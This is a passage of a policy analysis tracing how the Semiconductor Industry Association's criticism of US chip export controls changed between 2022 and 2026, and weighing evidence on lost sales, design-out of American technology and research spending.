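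*Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025), a report for the think tank ITIF, estimated that American chip companies would lose about $77 billion in the first year if they stopped selling chips to China completely. South Korean companies would gain $21 billion, EU companies $15 billion and mainland Chinese companies only $9 billion. If this is right, SIA had reason to worry about rivals in allied countries. But a complete cutoff is much more drastic than the actual controls, and the figures don't measure the effects of any actual rule.

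### Did customers design out American technology?

Many Chinese customers tried to remove American technology, some of them before the October 2022 rule. YMTC began a campaign in 2019 that occupied more than 800 staff at the company and its suppliers, according to press reports cited by CSIS. No significant US controls applied to YMTC then, so it was acting because it feared future ones. More recently, Chinese customers have asked toolmakers to keep US citizens out of their supply chains.

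These cases support SIA's claim that controls have a "psychological impact" beyond the goods they cover. Crosignani and colleagues found a similar effect on American sellers, which ended 50% to 75% more relationships with unlisted Chinese companies after BIS listed one of their customers. The listed companies found new Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers hardly changed.

There is less evidence that companies outside China are dropping American technology. Commenters and interviewees told GAO that this was happening, but GAO did not measure it.

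It is harder to tell how much of China's effort the controls caused, because China was seeking self-sufficiency in chip technology long before 2022. A 2006 plan called for it, and a 2015 roadmap set targets for chipmaking equipment, including Chinese-made extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, before 2030. The toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. China also came to dominate solar cell production without any US controls on the equipment.

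CSIS concluded that the controls increased demand for local chipmaking equipment from China's government and companies, but that this demand did not show the controls had sped up the equipment's development. Chinese toolmakers' research spending grew rapidly before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. In 2023 these companies supplied only about 10% to 15% of the equipment bought in China, nearly all of it for older chips.

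Chinese companies have gained more ground in AI chips. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese companies would hold 50% of the country's AI chip market in 2026. The controls probably contributed directly by keeping the best American products out of that market. But Chinese AI chips depended on foreign parts. Huawei bought high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors, mainly from Samsung until BIS restricted it in December 2024.

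The January 2026 rule offered a partial test of whether Chinese customers would return to American chips if they could. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). If so, BIS licences alone cannot win back those sales. That fits SIA's warning that lost customers may not return, but it also fits China's long-standing policy of buying local products.

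### Did American companies cut research?

SIA's predictions did not hold in the first two years. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compared research spending by 30 leading chip and equipment companies in the two years before and after the October 2022 rule. Spending rose by 68% at companies affected by the rule and by 27% at the others. The study identified affected companies from what they told investors, and gave each company equal weight so that the largest did not dominate the result.

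The controls almost certainly did not cause the extra growth. The affected companies sold advanced chips or the equipment to make them, and demand for both rose sharply with the AI boom. They might have spent even more if they could have sold freely to China as well.

A boom that raises revenue doesn't test SIA's argument about falling revenue. The 2019 restrictions on Huawei are a slightly better test because they came before the boom. In the two years that followed, research spending rose by about 30% at both affected and unaffected companies. Crosignani and colleagues found lower revenue but no significant fall in capital spending, which they took as a sign that the companies' long-term investment opportunities had not changed much.

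The BCG forecasts of large cuts therefore look too pessimistic so far for the controls that BIS actually imposed. Some analysts still expect the damage to come later. CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* argues that the controls have held China back in the short term, but that within a few years the damage to American industry may harm US security more than the controls help it.

### The reply from supporters

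CSIS's RAND-funded paper on toolmakers makes a strong case against SIA's position. It mainly argues that China will try to replace American technology whatever the United States does, so selling more to China would not persuade it to stop and would help it catch up. Before October 2022, foreign toolmakers trained Chinese engineers, fixed problems in advanced factories and sometimes did research for their Chinese customers.

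Allen also argued that controls shift demand for advanced equipment more than they eliminate it, because if China cannot make the most advanced chips, factories in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States will buy the machines and make them instead. ASML's finance chief told investors that the company forecasts sales from worldwide demand, with no separate assumption about China.

This is a good answer for toolmakers if allied countries apply the same controls. Otherwise, a foreign company can still take the Chinese order. It works less well for AI chips, since a Chinese company that cannot buy an Nvidia processor may buy one from Huawei. Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia processors in foreign data centres, which kept some of that demand with American suppliers, but the new rule has restricted this option since November 2026.

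## How did SIA's tone change from 2023 to 2026?

SIA's criticism of the chip controls grew sharper from summer 2023 to January 2025. After President Trump took office that month, SIA borrowed the new administration's language while still attacking the rules he had inherited. From September 2025, its strongest criticism was of bills in Congress. Its policy requests changed much less than its tone over these years.

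### The press statements of 2023

On 17 July 2023, nine months after its mild first statement, SIA asked Washington to pause new controls. In its *SIA Statement on Potential Additional Government Restrictions on Semiconductors* (2023), it urged the administration to "refrain from further restrictions" until it had consulted more with industry and outside experts to assess whether current and possible future controls were narrow, clear, consistently applied and "fully coordinated with allies". The pause could have been a long one, since coordination with allies also depended on other governments.

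SIA also raised two concerns it had left out in October 2022. It said losing access to China could undermine the CHIPS Act, and that repeated restrictions risked "continued escalatory retaliation by China". Two months earlier, China had barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from Micron, an SIA member. SIA called on both governments to ease tensions.

SIA described China as the largest commercial market for "commodity semiconductors", but the October 2022 rule did not restrict most sales of ordinary chips. SIA's argument was therefore more about how the controls might expand than about what they already covered.

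Chip industry officials were lobbying Congress at the time. The Washington Tariff & Trade Letter reported that Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded by telling the White House to put national security "ahead of commercial interests". SIA's case was that the two go together, so McCaul was rejecting its premise.

BIS tightened the controls anyway on 17 October 2023. SIA's response that day is the most comparable to its 2022 statement, because both have the same title and came out within hours of a rule. In 2022 SIA said it understood the security goal and asked for careful implementation. In 2023 it again accepted the need to protect national security, but warned that "overly broad, unilateral controls" could harm American industry "without advancing national security", because they encourage foreign customers to look elsewhere. It now doubted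 that such controls would work, but did not say that the new rule was one of them. It did not repeat its July request for a pause.

### The filings of 2024

SIA was more critical in the comments it filed on 17 January 2024, in the same docket as its January 2023 filing. A year earlier it had praised the administration's "serious attempts" to bring in allies. It now called those efforts "well-meaning" but wrote that the results "fall well short of the rhetoric". SIA correctly said that even where allies had adopted similar lists of controlled items, they had not matched the American controls on end uses and end users. It also said that American companies remained "severely disadvantaged", but gave no figures for the sales they had lost to foreign rivals.

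SIA did have new evidence about design-out. In a companion filing on chipmaking equipment, it cited a market analysis showing that Chinese toolmakers had won 47% of Chinese foundries' equipment tenders from January to August 2023. SIA blamed this partly on limits on servicing. If an American company cannot maintain a machine it has sold to a Chinese factory making older chips, which the controls did not target, the factory may replace the machine with a Chinese one. The 47% figure is much higher than CSIS's estimate of 10% to 15% of purchases that year. A count of tenders probably gives a cheap machine the same weight as an expensive one, so it may overstate Chinese toolmakers' progress.

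SIA also had a new argument for keeping controls at the cutting edge:

1. If a control covers only the most advanced products, a Chinese competitor gains a small protected market and must spend heavily to serve it.
2. The most advanced products keep improving, so the competitor may never catch up.
3. If the control also covers less advanced products, the protected market becomes much larger and the products are easier to make.
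4. The competitor can then justify a large investment and may win customers from American companies in older technologies too.

This is a better argument than a general appeal for narrow rules because it explains how wider controls could backfire. But it assumes that Chinese companies invest according to the size of their market, and China's government was subsidising them for other reasons.

In the same filing SIA proposed a "mass market exclusion" for AI chips. It would have exempted chips that anyone can buy from stock, in a shop or online, and install without much help from the supplier. SIA took the test from an existing exemption for software and argued that nobody can effectively control products sold this way. But the test has no performance limit, so a powerful graphics card sold to gamers would escape the control however useful it was for AI.

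SIA also wanted BIS to open its notification procedure to data-centre chips with a TPP below 4,800 but a high performance density. It saw no "logical reason" to exclude them, although BIS had added the density test to close the loophole for small chips.

BIS had asked whether technical features built into chips could justify exempting them from the controls. SIA was wary of these "on-chip governance" mechanisms because it expected foreign customers to avoid American chips if they feared US government monitoring, and it doubted that anyone could track the more than one trillion chips shipped each year. SIA addressed tracking again two years later, when Congress took up a bill on it.

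SIA still praised BIS when it agreed with the agency. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national can count as an export, even inside the United States. BIS had left these "deemed exports" out of the new controls. SIA called this approach "thoughtful" but asked BIS to extend the exclusion to related chip and computer technology. It said some earlier licences for foreign employees had conditions so strict that the employees could not do the jobs they were hired for.

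In April 2024 SIA objected to what BIS had presented as corrections and clarifications. The law prohibits deals intended to *evade* licensing requirements, but SIA feared that BIS now also wanted to stop companies from legally *avoiding* them, for example by reorganising their business in good faith. SIA asked BIS to withdraw its remarks or propose a rule defining evasion.

SIA's comments on one advisory subcommittee grew increasingly impatient. In January 2024 it welcomed the Commerce Department's plan to revive the presidential subcommittee on export controls, which would include industry. In April it urged the department to appoint members and hold a first meeting by mid-year. By March 2025 it was saying that the Biden administration had promised the subcommittee and "failed to deliver".

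### The AI Diffusion Rule

SIA used its harshest language about the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS released on 13 January 2025, a week before Trump's inauguration. Earlier rules had mainly targeted China and other countries under US arms embargoes. This one required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide and sorted countries into three groups:

- Eighteen low-risk countries could receive the chips through a broad licence exception.
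- China and other countries of concern remained under the existing restrictions.
- Every other country had a cap of 790 million TPP, after which BIS would presume to deny licences. That is about 37,600 chips with a TPP of 21,000 each. Some smaller orders did not need a licence, and approved data-centre operators had separate terms.

BIS wanted to keep advanced chips from being diverted to US adversaries and to direct them to countries that would use AI in line with American interests. It said the rule addressed only "the starkest risks" and would not affect most AI technology.

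SIA had objected a week before the rule came out, as SemiMedia's *SIA* (2025) reported. In *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025), SIA president John Neuffer said the association was "deeply disappointed" that the government was rushing out such a large change without "any meaningful input from industry". He warned of lasting damage to the American economy.

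SIA, SEMI and four other trade associations also wrote to President Biden that day. In *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025), they said they had learned of the plan only in December and accused the administration of an "unprecedented abandonment" of normal rulemaking. They asked Biden to stop issuing last-minute rules. BIS published another chip rule three days later.

The complaint about consultation comes from the associations themselves, who may define "meaningful" input differently than the government does. But BIS did issue the rule before inviting public comments, as it had in 2022 and 2023.

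### Filing under a new president

SIA sent its detailed comments on the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 April 2025, a month before the deadline, to give the new administration time to change the policy. It called the rule "flawed" and said it needed a "significant rethink". SIA quoted Trump's warning against "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" and argued that the rule conflicted with the executive order on AI that he had signed in January.

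Much of the filing is about the country caps. India and Luxembourg had the same cap despite their very different populations. Companies had a reason to apply early and request more than they needed, partly to block competitors. A single large cloud provider could use up a country's whole allowance. SIA also objected that NATO allies such as Poland and Czechia were in the capped group.

The rule published on 16 January made the counting harder. BIS worried that a customer could order a chip just small enough to avoid suspicion and have another company package it into something more powerful. It therefore told chip factories and packaging companies to presume that any advanced logic chip was a controlled AI chip unless they could show otherwise. SIA argued that unfinished chips would then count against the cap of each country they passed through during production. In its example, chips with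 a combined TPP of 0.9 million added 2.7 million to the totals. If SIA read the two rules correctly, this is a serious design fault, because the totals would depend partly on how often chips crossed borders.

SIA ended its general comments with four principles for any replacement. The government should:

- keep the United States the leader in designing and making AI chips;
- avoid encouraging foreign alternatives;
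- use accurate data, including a check on whether comparable foreign products are available;
- keep the rules simple enough for companies to follow and for BIS to enforce.

The list omits coordination with allies, SIA's biggest request in 2023. SIA had not given up on it. Only a month earlier, in comments on the January 16 rule, it had asked the government to align its controls with "other key supplier nations". SIA more likely left the request out because the AI Diffusion Rule restricted sales to many friendly countries, so asking those countries to adopt similar controls would have made little sense.

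BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and not enforce it. SIA got the result it wanted, but individual companies had also objected, and the new administration had its own reasons to drop one of Biden's last major rules.

In 2023 SIA had mainly wanted allies to restrict their own companies, but by 2025 it also wanted them to buy more from American companies. The *SIA Comments Executive Summary* (2025), written for a Commerce Department trade investigation, proposed an agreement with friendly countries to create "preferential markets" for American chips.

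### Bills in Congress

In September 2025 SIA addressed the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to put American buyers of AI chips ahead of foreign ones. Senators had included it in a draft of the annual defence bill, and there was a similar amendment in the House. Neuffer (2025) wrote to congressional leaders that an exporter would have to certify that no American buyer was waiting for the chips, or BIS would deny the licence by default.

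Neuffer argued that no company could make that promise. Many chips are made to order, so normal production time might count as a backlog. Any American could also hold up an export indefinitely by expressing interest in buying the chips. He also said the bill would extend controls to gaming chips and to more than 140 additional countries, and would "irreparably harm" global demand for American chips.

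This was even stronger language than SIA had used about the AI Diffusion Rule, but Neuffer directed it at Congress and presented SIA as defending the administration's AI Action Plan. Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the final defence bill. In January 2026, BIS adopted a milder version of the act's idea by making licences for some chip sales to China conditional on those sales not delaying American orders.

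SIA was more positive about policies to promote exports. In October 2025 it welcomed the American AI Exports Program, a Commerce Department effort to sell packages of American AI technology abroad.

In March 2026 SIA opposed the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to make sure advanced AI chips can reveal their location. A version published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) gave the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement, using whatever technology was "feasible and appropriate" when the bill became law. The bill's sponsors wanted to stop smuggling. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, said China would do "whatever it must" to catch up in AI. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* described a case in which the defendants had allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to swap labels.

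SIA's 2024 objections apply only partly to this bill. The bill covers only advanced chips, so nobody would have to track a trillion chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* also points out that the text does not require a "kill switch" for disabling chips remotely or a mechanism that stops them working in certain places. SIA's concern about trust is harder to dismiss, since a foreign customer may not want a chip that reports its location to anyone, even if the law doesn't require a kill switch.

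The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in late March, according to NBC News, and the bill was still before the full House in June. By then a group of companies had signed a letter supporting it and rejecting the claim that it would hurt American sales abroad, so SIA was not speaking for the whole technology industry.

SIA does not appear to have commented publicly on BIS's chip rules of January and November 2026. The January rule made some sales to China easier, so SIA had less to complain about. Its apparent silence on the November rule is more surprising, because that rule dealt with an issue SIA had raised itself. In its March 2025 comments on the administration's planned AI strategy, SIA noted that proposals to restrict AI, including one from the AI company Anthropic, focused on chips, although companies could also use computing power remotely without possessing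 the hardware. SIA said chip companies could not control this. The November rule restricts such remote use, but it does so by requiring licences from chip exporters. SIA still has time to file comments.

### What stayed the same

SIA accepted throughout that some export controls are necessary. It kept asking for narrow rules with specific security goals, and for industry to have a say before they took effect. It also continued to argue that foreign sales pay for American research. In January 2024 it could cite the Commerce Department, which had acknowledged that export controls may shrink companies' markets and so reduce the funds available for corporate research.

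Allied coordination also remained a priority. SIA listed it first among the export control recommendations in its January 2025 policy agenda, which it attached to its comments on the AI strategy. In the agenda, SIA also made a more ambitious request for a full review of whether past chip controls had met their goals and how far they had caused customers to design American technology out of their products.

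SIA's technical comments hardly changed in tone. In March 2025, for example, it asked BIS whether "dummy" transistors count towards a chip's transistor limit. Dummy transistors have no electrical function, but manufacturers add them to help make the layers of a chip even.

### Why did SIA become more critical?

SIA itself gave several reasons, including that the rules kept growing. The Biden administration had promised a "small yard, high fence" (strict controls on a few technologies), and SIA complained in its 2025 agenda that the yard had become "substantially bigger". But SIA did not always respond to a big rule with a strong statement. Its *Latest News* page for the weeks around BIS's major rule of December 2024 has no press release about the rule, although SIA filed comments in February.

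SIA reacted much more strongly to the AI Diffusion Rule than to the December rule. It had spent 2024 asking the government to open other markets to make up for lost business in China, and the AI Diffusion Rule then capped sales to most of the world. This is an inference, but SIA may have cared more about where a rule applied than about its size.

SIA also complained of lost sales, and its figures partly support this. China's share of US chip sales fell from 36% in 2021 to 31% in 2023, or from about $93 billion to $82 billion. American chip exports to all countries fell by 14% in 2023. The controls were probably not the only cause, since the chip market was weak worldwide that year. SIA was angriest in January 2025, soon after it reported the highest monthly global chip sales on record. This timing suggests that it was reacting more to fear of future losses than to losses it had already suffered.

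Chinese retaliation was another stated reason, and the threat was real. After BIS's December 2024 rule, four Chinese industry associations urged companies to reconsider buying American chips. CSET's *Four Chinese Industry Associations Issue Statements Condemning U.S. Sanctions* (2024) notes that the Communist Party controls such associations, so the statements probably reflected official concerns. Three weeks after the rule, in *SIA Statement on Biden Administration’s Launch of Section 301 Trade Investigation* (2024), Neuffer said that Beijing was seeking an "independent and controllable" chip industry. Beijing had that goal before the controls, so retaliation cannot explain all the business American companies were losing.

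Weak controls in allied countries clearly explain the change between SIA's January 2023 and January 2024 filings, because SIA itself gave that reason. They explain less of its anger about the AI Diffusion Rule, because American companies dominated the market for AI chips and allied competitors were poorly placed to take sales from them.

The change of president probably affected SIA's tone, although SIA never said so. It had little to lose by criticising the Biden administration a week before it left office, and it could attack the same rule in April without criticising Trump. Its apparent silence on the 2026 rules fits this explanation, but SIA may instead have raised its concerns in private.

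CHIPS Act funding is a weaker explanation. SIA might have held back while its members waited for grants and spoken more freely once they had them. Several large awards, including Intel's, became final in late 2024. But SIA had already asked for a pause in July 2023, and in 2025 it was still asking the Trump administration to pay out the grants and extend a tax credit for chip factories. On 6 January 2025 it issued two press releases, one objecting to the planned AI Diffusion Rule and the other welcoming a new CHIPS research centre in Arizona.
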